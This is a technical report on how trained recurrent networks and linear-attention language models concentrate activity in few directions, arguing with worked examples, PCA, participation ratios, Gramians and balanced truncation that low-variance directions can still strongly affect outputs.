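# Low-Dimensional Activity in Trained Recurrent Networks: What Explained Variance Misses and What Rarely Used Directions Do

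## Recurrent networks, principal components and explained variance

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step it combines the new input with its own previous activity, so earlier inputs can affect later outputs. Engineers use these networks for text and other sequences, and neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks as models of how populations of brain cells compute. A trained network may have hundreds of units, yet its activity often varies mostly along a handful of directions, and researchers commonly study those few and set the rest aside. How much the activity varies along a direction is a separate question from whether that direction matters to what the network does, and it is easy to confuse the two by using words like "dimension" loosely.

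### The hidden state as a moving point

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied networks that judge whether a review is favourable. They write the general form in two lines:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad \text{output}_t = w^\top h_t + b$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, the list of all unit activities at time step $t$, and $x_t$ is the input. $F$ is the update rule. The readout weights $w$ and the constant $b$ turn the hidden state into the output. Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and the parameters of $F$ until the outputs are close to the desired ones.

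For a concrete $F$, take the 100-unit networks of Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*. With their time constant of 10 milliseconds, a step of 1 millisecond, and the noise left out, the update is

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + 0.1\,\big(W \tanh(h_{t-1}) + B x_t\big)$$

Each unit keeps nine tenths of its old value and adds a tenth of a weighted sum. The recurrent weight matrix $W$ holds the strength of every connection from one unit to another, $B$ holds the input weights, and the function tanh squashes each activity into the range from −1 to 1. (In these networks the readout acts on the squashed values.)

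The activities of a hundred units are also the coordinates of one point, which moves as the network runs, in a space with one axis per unit. For three neurons, Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020) compare this space to a bedroom in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*. The three activities give the point's position along the length of the bed, from left to right, and in height. Over time, the point's path might fill the room, stay on a thin crumpled layer like a blanket on the floor, or follow a loop like a hula hoop leaning on the desk.

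A direction in this space is a vector $d$ of length one, and the activity along it is the projection $d^\top h_t$. Most directions mix many units, so the activity along them may not be visible in any single unit.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions along which the cloud of visited points is widest. The recipe, as Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, lays it out, is short:

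1. Collect the hidden states from all $T$ recorded time steps and subtract their average $\bar h$, which centres the cloud on the origin.
2. Compute the covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (h_t-\bar h)(h_t-\bar h)^\top$. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and its other entries measure how pairs of units vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $C$, the directions $v_k$ for which $C v_k = \lambda_k v_k$. They are at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of activity along $v_k$.
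4. Sort them by eigenvalue, largest first. These are the principal components (PCs), and the explained variance of the $k$-th is its share of the total, $\lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$.

Suppose a network has two units, each with variance 5, and their covariance is 3. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 8 and 2. The first PC, along which both units rise and fall together, explains 80% of the variance. The second, along which one rises as the other falls, explains the other 20%. Variance is four times as large along the first PC as along the second, even though the two units have equal variance.

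Shlens notes that the first $k$ PCs give the smallest mean squared error when each state is rebuilt from only $k$ numbers. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) adds that this error equals the variance of the dropped components, and that PCA has no target. The lack of a target matters for recurrent networks because the four steps of PCA use neither the readout nor the update rule.

The variance is also an average over whichever time steps the researcher recorded. For example, if activity along a direction is zero except on one step in a hundred, when it jumps to 5, its variance is about 0.25. That is a quarter of the variance along a direction where activity constantly alternates between −1 and 1. Low variance can therefore mean that activity along a direction is always weak or that it is occasionally strong, and PCA does not distinguish between the two. In this report, "rarely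 used direction" refers to the second case.

A whole list of eigenvalues is awkward to report, so researchers condense it. One way is to count the PCs needed to reach a threshold. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, give 80% as a common choice, while *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) uses 95% for networks that classify the intent behind a request. The participation ratio needs no threshold:

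$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

If $n$ eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero, the ratio is exactly $n$. Uneven eigenvalues pull it down. For a four-unit network with eigenvalues 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the sum is 10 and the sum of squares is 65.5, so the ratio is 100/65.5, or about 1.5. The 80% threshold gives one dimension for the same network and the 95% threshold gives three, while the covariance matrix has rank four, since activity varies at least a little in every direction. None of these answers is wrong. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the participation ratio as a lower bound on the rank and "softer" than it, and the softness comes from squaring the eigenvalues: the two smallest contribute 0.5 to a total of 65.5. (Some authors also divide by the number of units, among them Clark,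 Marschall and colleagues (2024), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, which would turn 1.5 into 0.38.)

Curved activity complicates the count further. If the hidden state runs evenly round a flat circle, one angle describes it completely, but the two eigenvalues are equal, so the participation ratio is 2. Jazayeri and Ostojic call the number of variables needed to describe the activity, here one, its intrinsic dimension, and the number of straight axes it spans, here two, its embedding dimension. Claims about the number of PCs concern the embedding dimension. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the participation ratio treats the cloud as an ellipsoid and can considerably overestimate the dimension of strongly curved activity. *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* (2026)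 likewise notes that the measure describes only the distribution of the covariance eigenvalues, not the full geometry of the activity.

### Fixed points, line attractors and Jacobians

Shuffle the time steps of a recording and PCA returns the same components. It describes where the point has been, but not how it gets from one place to the next. For that, researchers study the update rule itself, and they usually start where the motion stops. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays the same:

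$$h^* = F(h^*, x^*)$$

A fixed point is stable if nearby states move back towards it. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) calls stable fixed points the simplest model of memory. A single point can hold only one value, but a line attractor is a row of fixed or nearly fixed points, so it can hold many. The state stays wherever it is along the line and returns to the line if pushed off. In the review-judging networks, favourable words move the state one way along such a line and unfavourable words move it the other way, so the state's position stores the running total.

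To find out what a small push does, one takes derivatives. The recurrent Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the next hidden state with respect to the current one, and the input Jacobian is the same with respect to the input:

$$J^{\text{rec}}_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial h_j}, \qquad J^{\text{inp}}_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}$$

Near a fixed point, a small displacement $\Delta h$ and a small change of input $\Delta x$ then combine by simple addition:

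$$\Delta h_t \approx J^{\text{rec}} \Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}} \Delta x_t$$

The eigenvalues of the recurrent Jacobian show how long a displacement lasts. If a displacement along some direction is multiplied by 0.99 at each step, more than a third of it is left after a hundred steps, while at 0.5 per step about 3% is left after five. A line attractor has one eigenvalue very close to 1, for the direction along the line, and the others are clearly smaller in magnitude.

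For the 100-unit network above, both matrices are easy to write down. The input Jacobian is just $0.1B$, the same in every state, so an input has the same immediate effect on $h$ whatever the network has been doing. In gated networks, whose units multiply signals together as well as adding them, the input Jacobian can change from state to state. The recurrent Jacobian depends on the state even in the simple network:

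$$J^{\text{rec}}_{ij} = 0.9\,\delta_{ij} + 0.1\,W_{ij}\,\big(1-\tanh^2(h_j)\big)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The last factor is 1 for a unit at zero and about 0.01 for a unit at 3. Engelken and colleagues point out the consequence for strongly coupled random networks: most units sit far out on the flat part of the curve, and small changes in them hardly reach the other units. Large activity and large effect can thus come apart inside a single unit.

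Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) criticise these tools in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They argue that researchers choose the speed threshold for "slow points" subjectively, and that the linear approximation holds only close to true fixed points. They re-examined a well-known decision-making network in which earlier work had described a line of slow points as a line attractor. With the sensory input off, they found a curve along which the network's state moves slowly towards one stable fixed point. With the input on, the curve has two stable fixed points, one for each choice, with an unstable one between them. "Line attractor" is therefore best read as a useful approximation over the length of a trial, not as a strict mathematical description.

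### Three meanings of "dimension"

"Low-dimensional" may describe a network's activity, its weights, or the directions that affect its output. PCA measures only the dimension of the activity, through the spread of the eigenvalues of $C$.

The weight dimension comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, a_i b_i^\top$$

Each piece is a weight mode. It measures how much of the pattern $b_i$ is present in the squashed activity, multiplies that amount by the singular value $s_i$, and adds that much of the pattern $a_i$ to the network's recurrent input. The vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$ have length one, and the number of non-zero singular values is the rank of $W$. Mode $i$ accounts for a share $s_i^2/\sum_j s_j^2$ of the "variance" of the weights, and one can compute a participation ratio from the squared singular values just as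 from eigenvalues. Krause and colleagues call the $a_i$ the principal components of the weight matrix. The name is mathematically defensible, but a reader who skims may mistake a result about weights for one about activity.

The influence dimension is the number of directions in which a push makes a noticeable difference later. Near a fixed point, moving the state by a small amount $\varepsilon$ along $d$ changes the output $k$ steps later by about

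$$\varepsilon\, w^\top (J^{\text{rec}})^k d$$

A direction $d$ with $w^\top d = 0$ lies in the readout's null space, so pushing activity along it has no immediate effect on the output. It may still affect the output a few steps later, once the recurrent weights have carried part of the displacement out of the null space. The eigenvalues of $C$, which give the variance along each principal component, do not appear in $w^\top d$. Balanced truncation, a method from engineering, takes into account both the variance along a direction and its effect on the output, while PCA uses only the variance.

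Much confusion comes from switching between these three meanings, which is easy to do because theorems connect them. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, showed that when the connectivity is a random part plus a minimal low-dimensional structure, the dynamics are low-dimensional and follow from the connectivity. The update equation shows why this holds for low-rank weights. Recurrent input can push $h$ only along the patterns $a_i$, external input only along the columns of $B$, and any part of $h$ outside the span of these directions decays by a tenth at every step. Clark and colleagues extended the link to large random networks with many modes, where the activity dimension depends only on the overall variance of the weights and their effective rank (roughly, the number of dominant modes). But these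 networks were untrained, and the dependence fails once the patterns $a_i$ and $b_i$ overlap systematically, which one would expect training to cause.

Low-dimensional activity does not imply that $W$ has low rank, because activity that stays in a few directions may never engage most of $W$. Inferring low-dimensional activity from low-rank weights also needs care. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) starts from the fact that the rank of the weights bounds the dimension of the trajectories. It then measures how many modes hold 99% of the sum of the squared singular values, and concludes that the intrinsic dimension of the network's slow activity is low. That may well be true of those networks, but the bound concerns exact rank, and a matrix with 99% of that sum in a few modes can still have full rank.

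We also can't infer how many directions have influence from low-dimensional activity and full-rank weights together. Krause and colleagues trained networks with both properties and found that a small, specially selected set of weight directions was enough for the task. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) reports the same two properties in networks that track their location, but accurate performance in those networks depended on many weak modes. The results differ partly because Hawes and Nolan kept modes in order of singular value, while Krause and colleagues picked directions by their effect on the dynamics. This is a reason to doubt that the size of a mode's singular value is a good guide to its influence.

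### Why researchers reduce dimensions, and what they infer

Activity in a hundred dimensions cannot be plotted directly. Vyas and colleagues write that in many brain areas one can reduce recordings of a hundred neurons to ten or twenty dimensions and lose perhaps 5% of the variance. Plotting the first two or three then gives a sense of where the state is and how it moves, although they insist that quantitative analysis should keep enough dimensions to explain nearly all of the variance. Reducing dimensions can also simplify a network's equations. Marraffa and colleagues replaced the decision-making network's hundred coupled equations with one polynomial equation in a single variable, which reproduced the network's behaviour during the decision.

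People who reduce dimensionality often also dismiss directions with small variance, sometimes as a stated assumption and sometimes out of habit. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018), a widely taught account, describes these directions as noise that one can remove or ignore. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) presents explained variance as a measure of how much information survives the reduction. Similarly, Hawes and Nolan observe that researchers often treat structure in recurrent weights beyond the leading modes as residual complexity.

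Shlens states the assumption explicitly and calls it "strong, and sometimes, incorrect". It is reasonable in his example, where three cameras film a ball on a spring. The ball moves along one line, and any spread away from that line comes from imperfect cameras and other disturbances. Small variance means noise there because the measurement is noisy and the motion is known to be simple. In a trained recurrent network simulated on a computer, however, the researcher can read every unit exactly, and the only noise is what the researcher adds. What remains after the leading PCs is the network's own activity, and the update rule acts on it just as it acts on the rest. The signal-to-noise argument therefore does not carry over, and the inference that a direction with little variance has little function needs its own evidence.

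## How many dimensions trained networks appear to use

In recent measurements on trained networks with hundreds of recurrent units, two to about twenty principal components explained 90% of the variance. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers pooled before running PCA, which can change the count for the same network from four to twenty.

### Measurements in two small networks

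Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of the post-delay epochs on working memory error reduction*, trained networks of 256 recurrent tanh units to remember a colour, defined as an angle on a colour wheel. Twelve input units signal the colour. The network has to hold it through a delay of up to a second and, after a go signal, reproduce the input pattern on twelve output units. For the analysis, they switched off the noise and ran 1,000 trials per network with colours drawn evenly from the wheel. The dimension counts held across 50 networks of each of two kinds.

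In *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate its position in a simulated room from its velocity and a signal identifying the room. Its 500 recurrent units feed 100 output units, and a fixed formula converts the output activity into a position. After training, many output units resembled place cells, which are brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The researchers applied PCA to activity from 10,000 time steps in each of six rooms.

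| Activity | What was pooled | PCs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, 256 recurrent units | Delay only | 2 | over 90% |
| Same units | Whole trial | 3 | over 90% |
| Pettersen and colleagues, 500 recurrent units | One room | 4 | over 90% |
| Same units | All six rooms | about 20 | about 90% |
| 100 output units of the same network | One room | more than 25 | roughly 70–90% |
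| Same output units | All six rooms | more than 75 | nearly all |

The two components in the delay are expected for a colour wheel, because a flat ring of states spans two axes. Adding input and output units does not add colours, and networks with 6 or 20 of each had similarly few components.

In the place-cell network, the jump from four components to about twenty comes entirely from pooling activity across the rooms. If each of the six rooms used four directions of its own, the total would be 24, which is close to that number. The weights from the room signal are mostly negative and nearly uncorrelated between rooms, so Pettersen and colleagues suggest that each signal could separate its room from the others by silencing a different set of units. Recordings from the square room alone would show only four dimensions.

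The output counts are odder, because the outputs need far more components than the recurrent activity that drives them. A linear readout cannot have more dimensions than its input. But these output units set negative values to zero, so a smooth signal can become many small bumps, each confined to its own patch of floor. Bumps in different patches are hardly correlated, so PCA gives them separate components, even though position in the room has only two coordinates. Recurrent activity outside the first four components may also contribute if the output weights amplify it, but the counts alone don't show how much.

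### Rank in large recurrent language models

Some large language models also carry a recurrent state. In a linear-attention layer the state is a matrix $S_t$, which in the simplest version changes by

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

for each token, or piece of a word. The key $k_t$ marks where to store the value $v_t$, and a later query vector reads it back. The published numbers concern the rank of this matrix at a given moment, which is a different quantity from a count of PCs over time. A full-rank matrix that never changes has no activity variance at all, while a rank-one matrix that keeps changing can visit many directions.

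Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, examined Qwen3-Next, a 48-layer model whose linear-attention layers each have several heads, each with a 128-by-128 state matrix. For each head, they counted the singular values larger than one ten-thousandth of the largest. The count stayed near zero in about half the heads and climbed towards 128 in the others, and the same heads fell into each group whether the text was prose, code or mathematics. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, described the states of related models as low-rank, but they used a measure with no threshold, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The two findings need not conflict, because the measures can give very different results for the same matrix. For a matrix with one singular value of 1 and 127 of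 0.01, the threshold count is 128 and the other measure is 1.01.

Neither number reliably indicates how much of the model can be removed without harm. Nazari and Rusch removed half the key channels from Gated DeltaNet, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it briefly. Its perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) went from 16.8 to 16.3, probably because of the fine-tuning. But its accuracy at finding a planted fact in a long passage fell from 81.3% to 61.9%. Average prediction error on ordinary text evidently depends little on whatever is necessary for retrieval.

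Sun and colleagues found that removing low-rank heads cut retrieval from 93.8% to 46.9%, while removing high-rank heads cut it only to 90.6%. They conclude that the high-rank heads are largely redundant. That conclusion looks too strong, because in the version of the model trained for longer reasoning, removing high-rank heads cut retrieval from 90.6% to 62.5%. The scores are also all multiples of 1/32, as they would be on a test of 32 questions. If the test was that small, the drop from 93.8% to 90.6% is a single question. The drop from removing low-rank heads is much too large for a small test to explain, and it shows that a state with few dimensions can matter a great deal.

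### Why activity stays in few directions

Trained networks may use few dimensions because the task gives them little to represent. Clark and colleagues also raise this possibility for brain recordings, in which activity is typically higher-dimensional when the task is complicated or the animal has no task. The other possible explanation is low-rank structure in the recurrent weights, for which Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic worked out the theory in detail.

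In their simplest case the weights are a random matrix plus a rank-one matrix with entries $m_i n_j / N$, where $N$ is the number of units. In a large network the random contributions average out, and at equilibrium the mean input to unit $i$ is

$$\mu_i = \kappa m_i + I_i, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j [\phi_j]$$

where $I_i$ is the external input and $[\phi_j]$ is the average activity of unit $j$. The single number $\kappa$ measures how much of the pattern $n$ is present in the activity. Every unit receives that same number, scaled by its own $m_i$. Without external input the mean state therefore lies on a line along $m$, and with a fixed input pattern it lies in the plane of $m$ and $I$. In a simulated network of 3,500 units, the two leading PCs did lie in that plane. The random weights added activity in the other 3,498 directions, and it grew quickly as those weights became stronger.

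The structure shows up in the activity only if $\kappa$ is not zero. Activity along $m$ can sustain itself if $m$ and $n$ overlap strongly enough, or an input that overlaps with $n$ can start it. If $n$ is orthogonal to both $m$ and the input, the activity copies the input pattern, and PCA returns one dimension, which is the input direction rather than $m$.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic chose these weights by hand, but gradient descent can also produce low-rank weights and low-dimensional activity on a very simple task. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues, 2025) analyses the learning mathematically in networks with no squashing function. One noisy signal enters through a read-in vector, and the output should be a running total of that signal in which older inputs fade exponentially. When the initial weights are small, the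 read-in and readout vectors first turn towards a common direction. The recurrent weights grow a rank-one component along that direction, and from then on learning adjusts almost nothing else.

The task did not require this, though. Bordelon and colleagues also construct a network in which each unit feeds the next in a chain. Its weight matrix has nearly full rank, and 50 units are enough to bring the error below $10^{-16}$ for the decay rate in their main example. Gradient descent can also reach a different solution if it starts from large random weights. These already contain a range of timescales, which training can combine while hardly changing the recurrent weights. The dimension of the trained network's activity then depends on the size of the initial weights, even for the same target. A low count is therefore not necessarily the minimum the task requires, and another training run may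 arrive at a different one.

### Low-rank suppression

There is also a gap between low-rank weights and low-dimensional activity. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic assume that the structured part of the weights is weak, with entries of order $1/N$, and that the external input follows a fixed pattern. Wan and Rosenbaum (2025), in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, looked at what happens when the structured part is strong and the input varies in every direction. Their first example is

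$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + Wh + x, \qquad W = c\,u u^\top + W_1$$

where $u$ is a direction, $c = -10$, and $W_1$ is a random matrix whose singular values do not exceed about 1. The random part gives $W$ full rank, but one singular value near 10 stands far above the rest, so Wan and Rosenbaum call the matrix effectively low-rank. It would be natural to expect activity mostly along $u$.

The opposite happens. If the input changes slowly, the state settles near $h = (I-W)^{-1}x$, where $I$ is now the identity matrix. Without the random part, the response to an input along $u$ is $1/(1-c)$ times the input, or one eleventh of its size, while the response to an input at right angles to $u$ is the same size as the input. The response along $u$ is small because the large singular value is in the denominator. In the simulation, which included the random part, the response to a random input pattern was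 more than 11 times larger than the response to one along $u$. When the input fluctuated equally in all directions, the variance of activity along $u$ was more than 132 times smaller than along a random direction. Wan and Rosenbaum call this low-rank suppression.

It works by negative feedback. When the input pushes the state along $u$, the recurrent weights push back with ten elevenths of the input's strength. In a stable network, a strong rank-one term of this symmetric form must oppose the input, with $c$ negative, because a value above 1 would make activity along $u$ grow without limit. In a feedforward network, where the signal passes through $W$ once, the same matrix would amplify inputs along $u$ tenfold.

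PCA on this network gives a slowly falling spectrum, much like that of the input, with one exceptionally weak component at the end. This component lies within 8 degrees of $u$. A researcher who kept the leading components and dropped the weakest would discard the direction that dominates the connectivity.

The analysis of suppression assumes that a few singular values are much larger than the rest and that the network stays near a stable equilibrium. High-dimensional activity also requires high-dimensional input and strong weight modes that read from roughly the same directions that they write to. If one of these modes writes to a direction that no strong mode reads, nothing cancels the activity there, and a single PC can again account for an outsized share of the variance. Theorists often draw the two sets of directions independently at random, which makes them nearly orthogonal and gives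 low-dimensional activity. Wan and Rosenbaum argue that many natural networks are different, such as those with a nonzero average connection weight. In a related result, Clark and colleagues found that the activity dimension of their random networks was highest when the overlap between what a mode reads and what it writes was negative.

None of this contradicts the counts in the table. The place-cell network receives only a velocity and a room label, and Ye and colleagues switched off the noise, which would have pushed the state in every direction and probably raised their count. The networks in the suppression study were untrained, so we don't know how often training produces strong suppression. But the result does show that a few large singular values in the weights don't guarantee that activity will follow them, although this is commonly assumed.

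### What the count cannot tell

Even for a fixed network and set of conditions, the measured number of dimensions depends on how each unit's activity is scaled. Ten uncorrelated units with variance 1 have a participation ratio of 10. If the activity of one unit is multiplied by ten, the ratio falls to about 1.2, although the units are still uncorrelated. Many researchers therefore divide each unit's activity by its standard deviation before computing the ratio. Clark and colleagues studied this step in networks whose units had different gains (multipliers on their output). Dimension was highest for normalised activity and lowest for raw activity. However, normalising did not remove the effect of the gains, because units with large gains also drive the rest of the network more strongly.

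The threshold is just as arbitrary unless the eigenvalues fall off sharply at some point, and they may not, even when the weights have a sharp cutoff. In one simulation, Clark and colleagues built the weights entirely from a set number of equally strong components, and the variances of the PCs still declined smoothly. Published curves also don't always show the same quantity. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic plot each PC's share of the standard deviation instead of the variance, and two components that split the variance 80 to 20 split the standard deviation 67 to 33.

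Analysing only part of the trial can leave out activity the network needs. In the colour task, no two directions account for 90% of the variance over the whole trial, so the plane that suffices for the delay must miss at least a tenth of it. The stages after the delay also affect the answer. Ye and colleagues copied the state at the end of the delay from one network into another, which then produced the answer. Some networks had been trained on evenly distributed colours, and others on a distribution in which four colours were more common. When the test colour was a common one, errors were smaller if the second network had been trained on the uneven distribution, whichever kind of network had supplied the memory.

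Those two kinds of network also show that the number of dimensions may reveal little about behaviour. PCA on evenly sampled colours finds the same number in both, and their curves of cumulative explained variance largely overlap. Yet the networks trained with common colours remembered those colours significantly better, partly because the state drifted towards them during the delay.

In the integration networks of Bordelon and colleagues, activity is roughly one-dimensional both before and after learning. Before learning, the recurrent weights have almost no effect, and the state moves along the read-in vector because the input arrives along it. After learning, the state moves along the average of the initial read-in and readout vectors, about 45 degrees away. More importantly, one eigenvalue of the recurrent weights rises from near zero to 0.8 in their 250-unit example. After five units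 of time, an input now keeps 37% of its size, compared with 0.7% before learning. The task requires this longer memory, which also raises the variance along the leading direction. Explained variance barely changes, however, because it measures that direction's share of the total variance, which was already close to 100% before training.

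## Why variance and influence are different quantities

Since Rudolf Kalman's work in the 1960s, control engineers have distinguished how strongly inputs drive a direction from how strongly that direction affects the output (Corbin and Kramer, 2026, *Nonlinear Balanced Truncation Model Reduction Through Scalable Taylor Series*). Linear networks have an exact formula for each quantity, and the two formulas can rank directions in opposite orders even in a network with only two units.

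### The two Gramians

A linear network with input $u_t$ and readout matrix $R$ follows

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B u_t, \qquad y_t = R h_t$$

(Near a fixed point of a nonlinear network, the recurrent Jacobian plays the role of $A$.) Assume that the network is stable, so that any displacement eventually dies away. Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, define two matrices for such a system:

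$$P = \sum_{k\ge 0} A^k B B^\top (A^\top)^k, \qquad Q = \sum_{k\ge 0} (A^\top)^k R^\top R A^k$$

The controllability Gramian $P$ measures how strongly inputs drive each direction. An input $u$ changes the state by $A^k B u$ after $k$ further steps, and $P$ adds up the squares of these changes. The observability Gramian $Q$ measures how strongly each direction drives later output. If the state moves one unit along $d$ and no more input arrives, the output $k$ steps later is $R A^k d$, and $d^\top Q d$ is the total squared output over all steps. *Model Reduction of Linear Dynamical Systems via Balancing for Bayesian Inference* (Qian, Tabeart and colleagues, 2021) gives a matching interpretation of $P$, that $h^\top P^{-1} h$ is the smallest total squared input that can bring the state from zero to $h$.

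If the input is white noise, with unit variance and no correlation between channels or time steps, the covariance matrix of the hidden state is exactly $P$. This is because the hidden state is a sum of past inputs, each multiplied by some $A^k B$, and products of different inputs average to zero, leaving only the squares. PCA on this network's activity therefore returns the eigenvectors of $P$. The readout $R$ appears only in $Q$, which PCA does not use. With other kinds of input, the covariance also reflects correlations in the input, but it still does not contain $R$.

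### Two independent states

Suppose a network has two states that do not interact. Each has its own unit noise source and its own output. For a state with decay $a$, input gain $b$ and readout gain $c$, the variance $v$ satisfies $v = a^2 v + b^2$, so $v = b^2/(1-a^2)$. By the same reasoning, the state's entry in $Q$ is $c^2/(1-a^2)$.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decay per step, $a$ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
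| Input gain, $b$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Readout gain, $c$ | 0.1 | 5 |
| State variance (entry of $P$) | 5.26 | 0.0133 |
| Share of state variance | 99.75% | 0.25% |
| Entry of $Q$ | 0.0526 | 33.3 |
| Output variance | 0.0526 | 0.333 |
| Share of output variance | 14% | 86% |
| Hankel singular value | 0.53 | 0.67 |

State 2 accounts for 0.25% of the state variance but 86% of the output variance. A researcher who kept only the first principal component would report 99.75% explained variance and lose most of the output variance.

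The last row combines both Gramians using the Hankel singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $PQ$. For a single state, this is $|bc|/(1-a^2)$. State 2 ranks first by this measure, which reverses the ranking by variance, but its lead is modest, whereas the output variances differ by a factor of more than six. The lead is smaller because a Hankel singular value weights slow states more heavily, as their effects last longer. Under a constant input of 1, state 1 settles at 10 and state 2 at 0.2, and each produces an output of 1. How much a direction matters thus depends partly on the input, although 0.25% would not be a sensible estimate for state 2 under any of these inputs.

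The variance share also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying the input gain of state 2 by 50, to 5, and dividing its readout gain by 50, to 0.1, leaves the output unchanged for every input, but state 2 now holds 86% of the state variance. The Hankel singular values stay the same because they are invariant under any invertible change of coordinates. Two networks can therefore compute the same function but have opposite PCA results. The size of the readout weights is one factor that can determine which version training produces.

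### A small state that drives a large one

Independent states keep the arithmetic simple, but recurrent networks also pass activity from one direction to another. Consider

$$h_1(t+1) = 0.9\,h_1(t) + 2\,h_2(t), \qquad h_2(t+1) = 0.5\,h_2(t) + 0.1\,u(t), \qquad y = h_1$$

The readout ignores $h_2$. With white-noise input, the first PC lies within 2 degrees of the $h_1$ axis and explains 98.3% of the variance. But the input can reach $h_1$ only through $h_2$. If $u$ stays at 1, $h_2$ settles at 0.2 and the output at 4. Projecting the update rule onto the first PC removes almost all of this route, so the resulting one-dimensional model settles at about 0.1, even though it describes the recorded states well.

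Engineers meet the same problem when they model fluid flow, where they call PCA proper orthogonal decomposition (POD). *Modeling of Transitional Channel Flow Using Balanced Proper Orthogonal Decomposition* (Ilak and Rowley, 2008) simulates small disturbances in a fluid moving through a channel. The disturbances grow before they decay, and a model built from the leading PCs missed the growth unless it included many more components than a balanced model. When the disturbance came from a small actuator, some components with very little energy were important for reproducing the disturbance. *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation* (Otto, Padovan and Rowley, 2022) attributes such behaviour to non-normality, meaning that the eigenvectors of $A$ are not at right angles. A small displacement in one direction can then produce a large one in another, as a displacement in $h_2$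 does here.

A direction can also have low variance because the recording stopped early. If activity along it starts at 0.001 and grows by 10% per step, it is still only 0.045 after 40 steps, but would reach 13.8 after 100 if nothing limited it. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026), in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, warn that POD can drop weakly excited unstable directions for this reason. In their simulation of an upright flexible arm with 40 state variables and one unstable direction, a learned model, not POD, left out that direction. A controller based on the model let the arm hit the ground within half a second.

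### Balanced truncation

Balanced truncation, which Bruce Moore formalised in 1981, discards directions according to both Gramians. In most networks $P$ and $Q$ have different eigenvectors, so the method first looks for coordinates in which the two matrices are equal and diagonal:

1. Factor the Gramians as $P = XX^\top$ and $Q = YY^\top$.
2. Take the singular value decomposition $Y^\top X = U\Sigma V^\top$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the Hankel singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$
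3. Change coordinates to $z = T^{-1}h$, with $T = XV\Sigma^{-1/2}$. Both Gramians are now equal to $\Sigma$.
4. Keep the first $r$ coordinates of $z$ and drop the rest.

For the two independent states, step 3 only rescales, multiplying state 1 by 0.32 and state 2 by 7.1. Unlike PCs, the new axes are generally not at right angles in the original space.

The method comes with a guarantee. If $G$ is the map from inputs to outputs and $\hat G$ the map of the reduced network, then

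$$\|G - \hat G\|_\infty \le 2\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i$$

The left side is the largest possible ratio of the size of the output error to the size of the input when both networks start from zero. A signal's size is the square root of its summed squares. Dropping state 1 from the two-state example gives a bound of 1.05, and the true worst case is 1.0. In the example where $h_2$ drives $h_1$, the Hankel singular values are 2.36 and 0.39. A one-dimensional balanced model therefore settles within 0.79 of the correct output of 4, while the PCA model is off by 3.9. PCA's guarantee covers only the error in reconstructing the recorded states and does not bound the output error.

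The bound applies only to stable linear systems with fixed weights. The simplest state-space layers meet these conditions. The recurrence inside each layer is linear, and the nonlinear functions sit between layers. Chahine and colleagues used this to shrink such layers during training. On most tasks, they tried to shrink the layers four times during the first tenth of training, each time keeping just enough states to retain a chosen share of the summed Hankel singular values. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the best three of five runs.

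| Task | States kept | Cut during training | Small from the start | Full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (images as pixel sequences) | 93 of 384 | 85.7 | 81.8 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR10 | 57 of 384 | 84.4 | 78.2 | 86.5 |
| Sequential MNIST (handwritten digits) | 13 of 256 | 95.9 | 92.6 | 97.3 |
| ListOps (nested list operations) | 82 of 256 | 51.8 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
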